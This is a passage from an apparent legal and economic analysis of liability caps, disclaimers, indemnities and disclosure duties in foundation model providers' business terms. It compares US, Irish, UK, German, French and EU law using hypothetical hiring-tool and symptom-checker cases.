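The ranking company's position is close to Radin's limit. The company can bring a claim, but if doing so costs more than the $60,000 it could win, the remedy is mostly theoretical. But the company could have read the terms and asked a lawyer about them before building its product. Radin's point about society is stronger here than her point about consent, because hundreds of applicants depend on the provider's care and none of them was party to the contract.

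### The case for one-sided terms

Many economists think these complaints leave out the price. In *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability* (2003), Russell Korobkin illustrates this defence, which he later criticises, with the example of a warranty. Suppose a full warranty costs the seller $10 and is worth $15 to buyers. A seller that dropped the warranty and cut its price by $10 would lose its customers, since each would save $10 but give up something worth $15. If the warranty were worth only $5 to them, no seller could afford to offer it. This works without negotiation, provided buyers can compare sellers.

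Liability caps can be defended in the same way. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers paying $60,000 a year each, and every year ten of them lose $2 million each through its breaches. To cover those losses in full, it would have to charge every customer another $20,000, a third more. A recruitment company might think the extra protection worth the price, but a firm that uses the model to write product descriptions would not. The provider would have to charge both firms the increase unless it found out how each customer used the model.

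The Cato Institute's *Consumer Protection without Law* goes further, arguing that consumers could benefit from contracts enforceable only against them. A telephone company could then sue for unpaid bills, but its customers could not sue over poor service. Anthropic's commercial terms come fairly close to this on model quality, since customers must pay but get no warranty of performance.

A seller may also treat its customers better than the contract requires. *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets* (Bebchuk and Posner, 2006) defends one-sided terms on this basis. A seller that treats people badly loses future customers, while a consumer who makes unreasonable demands usually faces no similar loss. If courts cannot reliably tell fair demands from unfair ones, both sides may prefer a contract that lets the seller decide which demands to meet.

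Their example comes from a contract that Bebchuk and a co-author signed with Harvard University Press. It allowed the publisher to print the book without the authors' corrections if they missed a deadline that the publisher set. They asked to change the clause, but the publisher refused and told them not to worry. When they returned the proofs a little late, the publisher waited.

Suppose that helping a customer investigate a suspected fault costs a provider $1,000, and that the help is worth $4,000 to the customer in 30% of cases and $200 in the rest. A contract that guaranteed help would produce an average net benefit of 0.3 × $4,000 + 0.7 × $200 − $1,000 = $340 per request. If the provider were free to choose, and helped only in the cases where help is worth more than it costs, the average would be 0.3 × ($4,000 − $1,000) = $900. But if it helped in fewer than about 38% of those cases,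 customers and provider together would be better off with the guarantee.

Rakoff objects that Bebchuk and Posner give no reason to expect sellers to help in the right cases. A seller worried about its reputation will respond to how much trouble a customer can cause, whatever the merits of the complaint. A large bank with a weak complaint might therefore get an engineer's attention before the ranking company with a strong one.

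Reputation also depends on what other buyers can see. Arbel (2019), in *Reputation Failure*, notes that reputation can make up for buyers' lack of information, because a seller that cheats loses business. This should discourage a provider from suspending customers without good reason, since they would notice and complain. It works much less well when a provider finds an age bias and keeps it to itself, because customers may never discover the bias or may blame their own software.

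### The terms that buyers overlook

Korobkin accepts that competition improves the terms buyers consider, but objects that people can weigh only a few features of a product at once and usually ignore most of the contract. Sellers then have no reason to improve the ignored terms, and competition discourages them from doing so, because a seller that spends money on those terms has to charge more than its rivals. McCoy (2025) describes how a US restatement of consumer contract law was organised around the distinction between terms that affect buyers' decisions and terms that do not.

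Suppose detailed notice of model changes would cost a provider $100 per customer and save the ranking company $600 in testing. The company would be $500 better off paying $60,100 for a model with notice than $60,000 for the same model without it. But if it compares only price, speed and benchmark scores, it will choose the $60,000 model.

The history of foundation model contracts fits Korobkin's account fairly well. Providers quickly offered copyright indemnities after lawsuits alarmed business customers, but they have not moved as quickly to promise to provide test results or warn of known faults. This could be because few buyers ask for such promises, or because they cost more to keep.

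### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Another way to judge a term is to ask who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, developed this test for accidents around 1970. If the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply has to pay for the harm, that party has a reason to take precautions, and others need not duplicate them. For foundation models, which party that is depends on the type of failure.

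In one scenario, the provider updates the model, and the updated model gives lower scores to people with long careers. Suppose 500 recruitment firms use it. The provider could find the bias with a $50,000 test and publish the result, which each firm could then check on its own CVs for $400. The total cost would be $250,000. If each firm had to find the bias alone, at $4,000 each, the total would be $2 million. The provider's test would lower the combined cost with as few as 14 firms.

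In the other version, the ranking company tells the model to prefer "digital natives", which lowers older applicants' scores. The company could delete the phrase and check the effect in an afternoon. To prevent the problem, the provider would have to read every customer's instructions and understand every customer's product, which few customers would welcome.

OpenAI's May 2025 indemnity applies equally to both versions because it covers any third-party claim related to the customer's application. That is sensible for the badly written instructions but not for the faulty update. Anthropic's exception for its own violations of law comes closer to separating the two.

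To apply the test, the ranking company needs to know why scores have fallen, but it sees only that they have. If the older model version is still available, the company can run the same CVs and instructions through both versions. If scores drop only in the new version, that suggests the provider is responsible.

Information can also change who is best placed to act. Before anyone knows about the bias in the update, the provider can find it most easily. Once the provider has told its customers, the ranking company can keep using the old version or send the affected CVs to a recruiter. The provider may have reasons to stay silent, such as fear that applicants' lawyers will quote its warning. But passing on a result it already has is a very small burden compared with the harm, so this omission is much harder to justify than a cap on damages.

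### Whether regulated buyers can demand information

During the negotiations over the AI Act, one argument for regulating only downstream firms was that this would also influence model providers, because small firms that had to meet safety standards would buy only from providers that gave them enough information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) describes this argument and rejects it, because the providers' terms offered no such assurances and small firms probably lacked the power to change them. Its evidence predates the Act, so it could not show how providers would respond to buyers already under regulation. The high-risk duties have still not begun, so the argument remains largely untested.

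Customers' demands can influence developers, as the copyright indemnities show. The three developers with the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index also sell mainly to businesses. But a copyright indemnity suits almost every customer, while the ranking company wants results on age bias and the maker of a symptom checker wants to know which drugs the model confuses.

The ranking company also has little leverage over the provider. If it left, the provider would lose $60,000 a year, and preparing the results might cost more than that. Two hundred similar firms would together pay $12 million a year and could expect a better response. Yet each has a reason to wait for the others to ask, because a published result would help its competitors just as much. A provider with few high-risk customers might forbid high-risk uses instead.

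EU law also supports buyers. Under Article 53 and, from December 2027, Article 25(4), the ranking company can ask for something the provider is legally required to discuss.

### How far consumer theories fit businesses

Several of these theories are not meant to cover the ranking company. Bebchuk and Posner limit their main argument to consumers, because it depends on the buyer having no reputation to lose. A recruitment software company has one, so a provider has less need for one-sided terms to protect itself from unreasonable demands. Radin writes about mass-market forms. Hoffman's *Defeating the Empire of Forms* proposes making low-stakes written forms unenforceable, but only against consumers and employees.

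Rakoff also had consumers roughly in mind, but the features he used to define a contract of adhesion fit many small firms. For example, the drafter makes far more such contracts than the customer does, and the customer's main obligation is to pay money.

The usual reason for treating businesses differently from consumers is that businesses can read their contracts and take advice. For a small firm, that advice may not be worth the cost. If a lawyer charged $8,000 to review one provider's terms, comparing five providers would cost $40,000, or two-thirds of the ranking company's annual fee, and the company still could not change the terms. A bank that paid $6 million a year would spend less than 1% of its fee on the same review and might then negotiate. Other customers would not necessarily benefit, because the provider can give the bank a separate agreement and leave the standard terms unchanged.

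Rakoff therefore argues that even "sophisticated businesses" is too broad a category, and that scholars should look at particular trades. Carmakers, for example, buy parts on terms they write themselves, so a business buyer is not always the weaker party. The ranking company is more like a franchisee, which builds its business around another company's product and must follow rules that company can change.

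Downstream firms' contracts are also harder to defend than consumers' because they affect more people outside the contract. A consumer who accepts a bad warranty mostly risks their own money, while the ranking company's contract affects applicants who never saw it. In *Freedom of Contract at Common Law*, Schwartz and Sepe defend enforcing the terms that strong parties offer weak ones, but only if both parties are informed, competent and free from coercion, and if performing the contract harms no one else. A liability cap between a provider and a well-advised bank could meet those conditions. If the provider knows that its model marks down older applicants and the ranking company does not, the company is uninformed and the applicants are harmed.

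## When courts refuse to enforce standard terms between businesses

Under the terms it accepted, the ranking company could recover at most $60,000 of its $2 million loss. But those terms bind it only as far as the law allows, which varies a great deal between countries. For example, a German court would probably refuse to enforce a liability cap that an Irish court would probably uphold.

### Whose law applies, and who decides

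The model provider usually chooses which law governs the contract. Anthropic applies Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law to everyone else. OpenAI's May 2025 terms made the same division, and ConductAtlas' *Governing law and exclusive jurisdiction for claims* (2026) quotes a clause from the January 2026 version that uses the same defined terms.

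ConductAtlas' *California law governs for non-government entities* (2026) quotes Google Cloud's default clause, which sends all claims to the courts of Santa Clara County. Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* replaces that clause for customers in some countries, including India and several in the Middle East, but not for those in the EU or UK. AWS serves most European customers through a Luxembourg company, and its standard agreement does not require that company's customers to arbitrate. Mistral chooses French law and the Paris courts for European customers, according to ConductAtlas' *Governing law for all other customers is France* (2026).

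| Provider | European customers | US customers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Irish law, arbitration in Dublin | California law, arbitration in San Francisco |
| OpenAI | Irish law, arbitration | California law, arbitration |
| AWS | Courts | Arbitration |
| Google Cloud | California law and courts | California law and courts |
| Mistral (through a cloud company or reseller) | French law, Paris courts | California law and courts |

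Arbitrators normally send their decisions only to the parties, so the ranking company cannot look up whether an arbitrator has refused to enforce Anthropic's cap against an earlier customer. It may also be unable to get an arbitrator's legal mistake corrected. In Moncharsh v. Heily & Blase (1992), the California Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot overturn an award because of such a mistake, and Irish courts do not hear appeals on points of law from arbitrations either.

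Anthropic's terms let either party ask a court for equitable relief, such as an order to do or stop something. OpenAI's exception covers orders to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which OpenAI is more likely to want than its customers are. Courts have issued few rulings on AI contracts, so the best guides are older cases about software, barbecue sauce and machinery.

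### What no contract can excuse in California

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, for "willful injury" to others or their property, or for breaking the law. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc.* (Liu, 2025), the state's Supreme Court unanimously applied this rule to liability caps between businesses.

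New England Country Foods sold a barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's and paid VanLaw to make it. Its contract with VanLaw ruled out claims for lost profits and capped other damages at two years' revenue from the products. New England alleged that VanLaw secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, which then dropped New England. New England sued VanLaw for $6 million in lost profits, plus punitive damages, and a federal court dismissed the case because of the contract's limits.

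The Supreme Court held that a limit on damages for wilful injury is as void as a complete release. It reasoned that the legislature had not meant to let companies negotiate how much they would owe for deliberately harming each other. The rule applied even though both sides were businesses that had bargained over the contract.

The same opinion leaves a liability cap enforceable against most of the claims it normally covers, because section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. To defeat the cap under that section, the customer has to show conduct, such as fraud, that would be unlawful even if there were no contract.

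The meaning of "willful injury" is also unclear. The court assumed that New England's claims qualified but, as Steptoe's *State Supreme Court year in review* points out, did not decide whether every intentional wrong does. A provider that released a model it knew to be biased would argue that it never meant to hurt anyone. The law firm Pillsbury expects disputes over the line between an unethical breach and willful misconduct to last well beyond the early stages of a lawsuit. That would make them expensive for both sides and might encourage a provider to settle.

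Customers might also get around Anthropic's liability cap in cases of gross negligence, for which the cap, unlike OpenAI's, makes no exception. In City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court (2007), the court refused to enforce advance releases from liability for gross negligence. That case involved a full release, but Liu cites wide agreement among courts that limits on liability and full releases should be treated alike.

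The economic loss rule might still prevent the company from bringing a negligence claim. The rule generally stops one party to a contract from suing the other in tort unless it suffered harm beyond a broken promise, and the company lost only money, with no injury or property damage.

Section 1668's rule on violations of law covers negligent violations as well as deliberate ones. In Epochal Enterprises v. LF Encinitas Properties (2024), an appeal court held that a landlord could not rely on a waiver of lost profits after failing to disclose asbestos. If a statute required a provider to disclose a known age bias and the provider failed to do so, the ranking company could make the same argument. The company would first need a law that let it claim damages, because section 1668 only removes a defence.

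The clause requiring customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims about their applications may also be weaker in California than it looks. In Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon (1975), the state's Supreme Court said that a general indemnity normally does not cover harm caused by the protected party's own active negligence. OpenAI's clause does not mention its own negligence. If a careless update by OpenAI caused the age bias, the company would have a reasonable argument for refusing to reimburse OpenAI's $700,000 in damages and legal costs.

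### Unconscionability, and why businesses seldom prove it

Even if the provider has only broken the contract, a customer in California can argue that a limit on liability is unconscionable. The customer has to show both an unfair process, such as a take-it-or-leave-it form or a hidden term, and an unfair result, meaning a term that is unduly harsh or one-sided. The more unfair one of these is, the less unfair the other has to be. The arbitrator or court judges the term as of the day the parties made the contract, so a huge loss later does not make a cap unconscionable.

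Courts usually enforce standard terms against businesses because judges expect them to read what they sign. In A & M Produce v. FMC (1982), however, a farming company won after buying a tomato-sorting machine that could not handle its crop. The seller had put a warranty disclaimer and an exclusion of consequential damages on the back of its form without pointing them out. The appeals court refused to enforce either, partly because only the seller could reasonably have prevented the loss, by not selling the farm an inadequate machine.

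The ranking company could make a similar argument about an update that only the provider had the means to test. But courts more often uphold clauses that limit damages. In Food Safety Net Services v. Eco Safe Systems (2012), another California appeal court upheld a clause excluding lost profits and consequential damages in a contract to study food-disinfection equipment.

A court would probably enforce Anthropic's disclaimer, since it is in capital letters and resembles those of other software companies. It would probably enforce the twelve-month cap too, because the cap formally applies to both sides and rises with the price. A downstream firm would have the best chance of challenging OpenAI's uncapped indemnity, because a small customer would hardly expect to pay for OpenAI's mistakes.

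### Rules for goods

The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted for sales of goods, lets a seller exclude the implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. The seller can do this by mentioning "merchantability" conspicuously or by using words such as "as is". Anthropic and OpenAI do both in their terms.

The Code also restores a buyer's other remedies if the contract's only remedy "fails of its essential purpose". This can happen when a seller promises only repairs and then cannot repair the product. The rule would not help the ranking company much, because neither provider limits the company's remedies to repairs, and a cap does not fail just because the loss exceeds it. Both contracts state that their limits apply even if a remedy fails in this way. California's version of the Code treats an exclusion of commercial losses as valid unless the buyer proves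 that it is unconscionable.

The Code's rules on the sale of goods may not apply to the contract. Some courts have treated packaged software as goods, but a company that sends CVs to a provider's servers and gets back scores has bought something closer to a service. A court could still apply them by analogy, though the company would gain little.

### Irish law

European customers of Anthropic and OpenAI must look first to Irish law, which mostly leaves service contracts between businesses alone. The Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a promise that a supplier will act with due skill, care and diligence, but a supplier dealing with another business can exclude that promise without showing that the exclusion is fair. A court would therefore probably enforce the "as is" disclaimer, the indemnity and, for ordinary carelessness, the liability cap.

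A customer might still rely on an old and disputed exception for breaches that go to the root of the contract. In Clayton Love v. British and Irish Steam Packet (1970), a carrier ruined a cargo of frozen scampi by loading it at the wrong temperature, and Ireland's Supreme Court refused on this ground to let the carrier rely on its exclusion clause. English courts have since abandoned the doctrine, and its remaining force in Ireland is uncertain. It would be harder to apply to a biased model update, because the model would still do most of what the customer paid for.

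Irish courts also tend to read ambiguous terms against whoever wrote them. This could help with the missing start date in Anthropic's cap, although Anthropic's terms treat neither side as the drafter.

OpenAI's exception for gross negligence may be more useful to a downstream firm. In ICDL v. ECDL Foundation, which reached Ireland's Supreme Court in 2012, the courts treated gross negligence as falling short of the required standard of care by a significant margin. Releasing an update after testers had reported an age bias could well meet that test.

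### What customers would get under their own law

A British firm would do better under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. If a business buys on a seller's written standard terms, a clause limiting the seller's liability for breach of contract has to be reasonable. Judges consider the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer knew or should have known about the term, and, for a cap, the seller's resources and access to insurance.

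The facts of St Albans City Council v. International Computers (1996) are unusually close to the ranking company's position. Faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The supplier's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, although it was insured for £50 million. The Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that the cap was unreasonable.

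In Watford Electronics v. Sanderson (2001), the same court upheld a cap equal to the price of a computer system, because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. The ranking company did not negotiate, so it could expect a court to treat it more like St Albans. The disclaimer would face the same test if it took away something the company could reasonably expect. The Act no longer has a general test for indemnities, so OpenAI's indemnity would be harder to challenge.

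German law restricts standard terms between businesses the most. Under section 307 of the Civil Code, a standard term is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other party, even if that party is a business. Suppliers cannot use standard terms to limit liability for gross negligence. For ordinary carelessness in an essential duty, they can limit it only to losses typical and foreseeable for that kind of contract. Anthropic's cap would probably fail the rule on gross negligence. OpenAI's cap makes an exception for gross negligence but could fail the rule on foreseeable losses, since it limits liability to a year's fees, which may be far less than the foreseeable loss from a faulty hiring tool.

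German courts strike out a void standard term entirely instead of cutting it back to what the law allows. If the term limited the supplier's liability, the supplier then has unlimited liability under the ordinary law. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" does not normally save the term. German courts also generally reject standard terms that make a business pay regardless of fault, which would put OpenAI's indemnity in doubt.

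Whether a court would enforce the disclaimer is harder to predict. In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated software supplied over the internet as rented, which means the provider has to keep it in the agreed condition. A clause that frees the provider from correcting any defects conflicts with that duty. But the ranking company would still have to show that the parties had agreed on accurate scores, even though the provider had promised only access to a general-purpose model.

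France has two overlapping rules. Article 1171 of the Civil Code cancels non-negotiable terms in a contract of adhesion if they create a "significant imbalance" between the parties' rights and obligations, but it does not let a court review the price or the main subject of the contract. The Commercial Code has a similar rule for dealings between businesses. The Court of Cassation held in 2022 that Article 1171 applies between businesses only where the more specific rules do not, so a French customer of Mistral would probably have to use the Commercial Code.

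Mistral AI's terms for models bought through a cloud company or reseller cap liability only for Mistral, while the customer gives an uncapped indemnity for its own products. A court might consider this unbalanced, but it probably wouldn't object to the disclaimer, since Mistral still promises that the model will conform to its documentation.

French courts do uphold liability caps in software contracts. Faurecia, a car parts maker, sued Oracle for failing to deliver promised software. In 2010, the Court of Cassation upheld Oracle's cap because the amount was not derisory and the price reflected how the parties had divided the risk. A foundation model provider could defend a cap of one year's fees in the same way, but French law would not let it rely on the cap for deliberate or gross misconduct.

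### Whether a choice-of-law clause escapes these rules

A choice of Irish law normally displaces the German review of standard terms when a Munich company buys from Anthropic. The EU's Rome I Regulation lets businesses choose which country's law governs their contract, but they cannot avoid a country's mandatory rules if everything else about the contract is connected to that country alone. The Munich company deals with Anthropic Ireland, so its contract has a real connection to a second country.

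The UK Act exempts international contracts for supplying goods, but this should not affect a firm buying access to a model. The Act's main controls also do not apply if UK law governs a contract only because the parties chose it, so a firm with no connection to Britain cannot get their protection by choosing English law. If the parties chose foreign law, the Act still applies where one side imposed that choice wholly or mainly to evade the Act, but a company that uses Irish law for all its European customers could easily give another reason.

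French law is more protective. In a 2020 case about Expedia's contracts with French hotels, the Court of Cassation treated the Commercial Code's rule on significant imbalance as applying whatever law the parties had chosen. The French economy minister brought that case, so it is less certain that a private company could use the rule this way, particularly before an arbitrator in Dublin.

These rules can leave the ranking company owing its customer more than it can recover from Anthropic. If it is based in Munich and sells to a German employer under its own standard terms, it cannot avoid German law by choosing another country's law. Suppose the employer loses $300,000 through the company's carelessness, and the company's terms cap its liability at $12,000. A German court could strike out the cap and award the full amount. If the fault originated in Anthropic's model, the company could recover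 at most $60,000 from Anthropic under Irish law and would bear the other $240,000 itself.

### The Data Act

Article 13 of the EU's Data Act makes certain unfair terms unenforceable if one business imposes them on another. It applies in Ireland as well as Germany, so choosing Irish law does not avoid it. It covers contracts made after 12 September 2025 and, from September 2027, some older long-running ones. A term that limits liability for intentional acts or gross negligence is always unfair, and one that inappropriately limits liability for breaking data-related obligations is presumed to be unfair.

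Article 13 covers only terms about access to data, the use of data, and liability for breaches of data-related obligations. If gross negligence by Anthropic exposed the applicants' CVs, the company could argue that it was not bound by the twelve-month cap. It could not argue this about biased scores, because terms about the quality of a model's judgements fall outside those categories. Nor could it use the article to demand Anthropic's test results.

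The customer must have tried to negotiate the term and failed, so a company that clicked "I agree" without asking for changes may get no protection. Before accepting, the ranking company should email the provider to ask for a higher liability cap for data breaches and keep the reply, because even a refusal would be useful evidence that it tried to negotiate.

An EU court will still apply protections such as Article 13 to a contract that chooses the law of a country outside the EU, if everything else about the contract is connected to the EU. But Google Cloud's contract requires European customers to sue in California, where a court would apply its own choice-of-law rules.

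### When a provider has to speak

Even if the ranking company got every clause struck down, it would recover up to $2 million instead of $60,000, perhaps two years after the tool rejected the last applicant. It might see the provider's test results during the proceedings, but by then it would be too late to correct the rankings. Unlimited liability could encourage providers to test more thoroughly, but it could also discourage them from recording the results.

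The law comes closest to giving the company information in advance when a provider's silence would be misleading. A business does not normally have to volunteer the weaknesses of what it sells. Under California law, it may have to if it:

- owes the customer a special duty of loyalty;
- has exclusive knowledge of important facts that the customer does not know;
- actively conceals those facts;
- reveals some of the facts but leaves out others that would change the picture.

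The last of these fits a system card well. Suppose a provider reported that its model passed a general test for age stereotypes, but left out its finding that the model scored older applicants' CVs four points lower. Each published sentence would be true, but the card would mislead a firm building a hiring tool. The firm would have to show that the provider meant to deceive customers, and that the firm relied on the card and lost money as a result. An honest mistake or a vague warning by the provider would not be enough.

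If the company could prove fraud, the cap would not protect the provider. In a 1966 case that Liu describes, a seller marketed tomato seeds as early-maturing while knowing that some would mature late, and the growers lost half a field. The seller's warranty limited damages to the price of the seeds. The court held that this limit did not apply to deliberate misrepresentation, and that section 1668 would have voided it if it had applied.

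False reassurance during a contract can also support a fraud claim. In Robinson Helicopter v. Dana (2004), a supplier changed how it made a clutch without telling the helicopter manufacturer, and kept certifying that the part met the original specification. The California Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue for fraud as well as breach of contract. A provider that altered a fixed model version and told customers it had not changed would be in much the same position.

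A customer will find it harder to challenge a provider that only stayed silent. In Rattagan v. Uber (2024), the California Supreme Court allowed claims for concealment during a contract, but only if the duty to speak exists independently of the contract and the concealment exposes the customer to a risk beyond what the parties reasonably expected. A provider could argue that everyone expects some bias in an AI model. The customer would answer that it did not expect the provider to find a specific bias and hide it.

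In Ireland, too, a half-truth can be a misrepresentation. If a statement was true when the provider made it but becomes false before the customer signs, the provider normally has to correct it. The 1980 Act also requires terms that exclude liability for misrepresentation to be fair and reasonable, even in a service contract between businesses. Anthropic's European customers therefore have more protection against a misleading statement made before the contract than against a poor model.

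French law is the most demanding. Under Article 1112-1 of the Civil Code, anyone who knows something decisive for the other party's decision to contract must disclose it if the other party is legitimately unaware of it or trusts them to disclose it. The parties cannot exclude this duty. A French recruitment company could use it to argue that Mistral should have disclosed a known age bias in its model before the sale. The duty applies only before the parties make a contract, so it would not cover a bias that Mistral discovered six months later, at least until the parties agreed on a new contract.

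Before it signs, the ranking company can ask whether the provider has found that this model scores older people's CVs lower than equivalent CVs from younger people. A false answer could support a claim for misrepresentation, and if the provider refuses to answer, the company would know to test for this first.

A downstream firm should get a provider's answer in a signed order form if it can. OpenAI's agreement supersedes earlier communications, Mistral AI's terms exclude statements by its employees, and AWS refuses to be bound by additional terms in its answers to customers' questionnaires. These clauses could stop an honest and useful answer from becoming a contractual promise, though they would not normally protect a provider that lied.

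## Liability to injured people that a contract cannot remove

A contract normally binds only the parties who made it, a rule lawyers call privity. The liability caps in the chain therefore do not reduce what the ranking company, the employer or the model provider owes a rejected applicant under the general law.

The ranking company is responsible for its own product, even if its provider promised nothing about accuracy. The provider cannot rely on its "as is" disclaimer against the applicant, though it may argue that it owed the applicant no duty. The contract between the two companies affects only which of them ultimately bears the cost.

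A patient who uses a symptom checker has probably accepted its maker's terms. But in the EU, a law that takes effect this month prevents the maker from using those terms to limit its liability for an injury.

### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive explicitly covers software, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from "after 9 December").

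The European Union's directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Its preamble states that discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, so rejected job applicants will get little from it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money that the agent loses.

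The directive matters much more to the maker of a symptom checker. Suppose a small company pays €60,000 a year for a foundation model and builds a symptom checker on it. The provider updates the model, and the tool starts to confuse two drugs with similar names. A patient follows its advice and suffers an injury that a court values at €300,000.

The patient has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, even if the small print lists its possible errors.

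The company is liable as the manufacturer, and it cannot defend itself by showing that the tool was safe at launch. The directive removes that defence for faults in software and updates within the manufacturer's control. Another firm's updates count as within its control if the manufacturer consents to them. The company has arguably consented by accepting terms that let the provider change the model, so it would be liable for a faulty update even if nobody told it about the update.

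The company might still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. If the provider's testers had noticed the confusion without disclosing it, the company could say that their finding was not accessible. The patient would reply that the company could have found the same fault by testing its own tool. Member states may remove this defence for some types of product.

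A symptom checker that was on the market before 9 December stays under the old rules until someone substantially modifies it. Replacing the underlying model could count as a substantial modification, for example if it increased the risk in a way that the company's first risk assessment had not foreseen. The company might therefore come under the new directive because its provider retired a model.

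### Whether a model reached through an API is a component

The patient may prefer to sue the model provider, which has more money. The directive allows this if the provider made a defective component, the company integrated it or agreed to its integration, and the component made the whole product defective.

A model reached through an API probably qualifies as a component. The directive treats software as a product however the customer gets it, and defines a component as any tangible or intangible item integrated into a product or connected with it. It does not cover services as such, but it does cover a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Even if the provider argued that it sells a service, the directive would probably still apply, because the symptom checker cannot answer questions without the model.

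No court has decided whether a provider can avoid liability by arguing that its model's answers are information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The provider could cite the Krone case of 2021, in which the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it printed dangerous health advice. The comparison is weak, because the patient would be complaining about the software that produced the advice, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage when it runs.

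The provider is also not liable if the defect comes from the design of the company's product. It could blame the company's instructions to the model, or the decision to use a general-purpose model for medicine. OpenAI would cite its statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis. That would help its defence, but a court also has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and many people ask these models about their health.

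Reed and colleagues point out that a risk can arise from the way technologies from different suppliers interact. For example, the model might give drug names correctly, but the company's software might shorten two of them to the same abbreviation. The patient could still recover damages from the company, because the symptom checker as a whole is defective, but probably not from the provider.

A company faces greater liability risk when it uses an open-source model, because the directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, and the patient has no claim against the developer under the directive. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a large business gives a model away to attract paying customers.

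### Evidence the patient can get and the company cannot

Once a patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. It can also require the defendant to compile scattered records into a new document. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

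A patient who sued the model provider could therefore ask for the test results that the symptom checker's maker had no contractual right to see. The maker would not gain a similar right if it were sued. The directive lets a defendant request evidence from the claimant, but it does not regulate requests to third parties and has no rule that lets one defendant demand documents from another. National procedural law may let the maker obtain the results, but only after someone has been hurt.

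Poor records can also count against a company. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The preamble mentions products that lack the logging equipment the law requires.

If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the causal link, provided that the patient shows it is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such technology. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the company would need evidence about how the model behaves, and the provider holds much of that evidence.

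### Who pays in the end

If both firms are liable, the patient can collect the full €300,000 from either. The firm that pays may then claim a share from the other, which is called recourse. Under the directive, no contract or national law may limit liability "in relation to the injured person", but national law governs recourse between the firms.

Suppose a court finds the provider responsible for two-thirds of the harm. The company's final bill would depend on which contract terms survive:

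| Who pays the patient first | Term that applies between the firms | Company bears | Provider bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Company | Provider's cap of €60,000 | €240,000 | €60,000 |
| Provider | None | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Provider | Company's uncapped indemnity | €300,000 | €0 |

The directive expressly allows one kind of waiver, in which a manufacturer that integrates another firm's software agrees not to seek recourse against that firm. The firm must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, normally counting connected companies. The large model providers are all far too big to qualify. The symptom checker's maker might benefit from the rule if it supplied its tool as part of a larger hospital system.

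The waiver is limited to small suppliers, so a downstream firm can argue that large suppliers are not allowed one. If any supplier could obtain a waiver, the size limit would have no purpose. The same argument should apply to a cap of €60,000 on a €200,000 share, which waives the other €140,000, and to an uncapped indemnity, which goes further still.

A provider would answer that the directive contains no such ban, although its drafters wrote a clear one to protect injured people. On this view, the rule about small suppliers only guarantees that their waivers are valid in every member state, and national law decides whether other suppliers' waivers are valid. The text fits this reading slightly better, because the article on recourse refers to national law without qualification. A company should therefore assume that a cap can reduce its recourse, unless a court strikes it out under the rules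 on standard terms.

### National laws and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025, but a company that sells across the EU has to check each country separately. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, as the Court of Justice held in Faccini Dori (1994). The national court would still have to interpret its existing law in line with the directive as far as it could.

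A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI liability directive, would have done more for rejected applicants. In claims based on fault, it would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split over the idea in October 2026. Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The AI Act does not give an injured person a right to damages, however, so it is a poor substitute on this point. Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal, and the difficulty of assigning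 responsibility along the chain, with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### Three North American cases

Courts in the United States and Canada have mostly applied older law to AI. Three cases each concern a different firm in the chain.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

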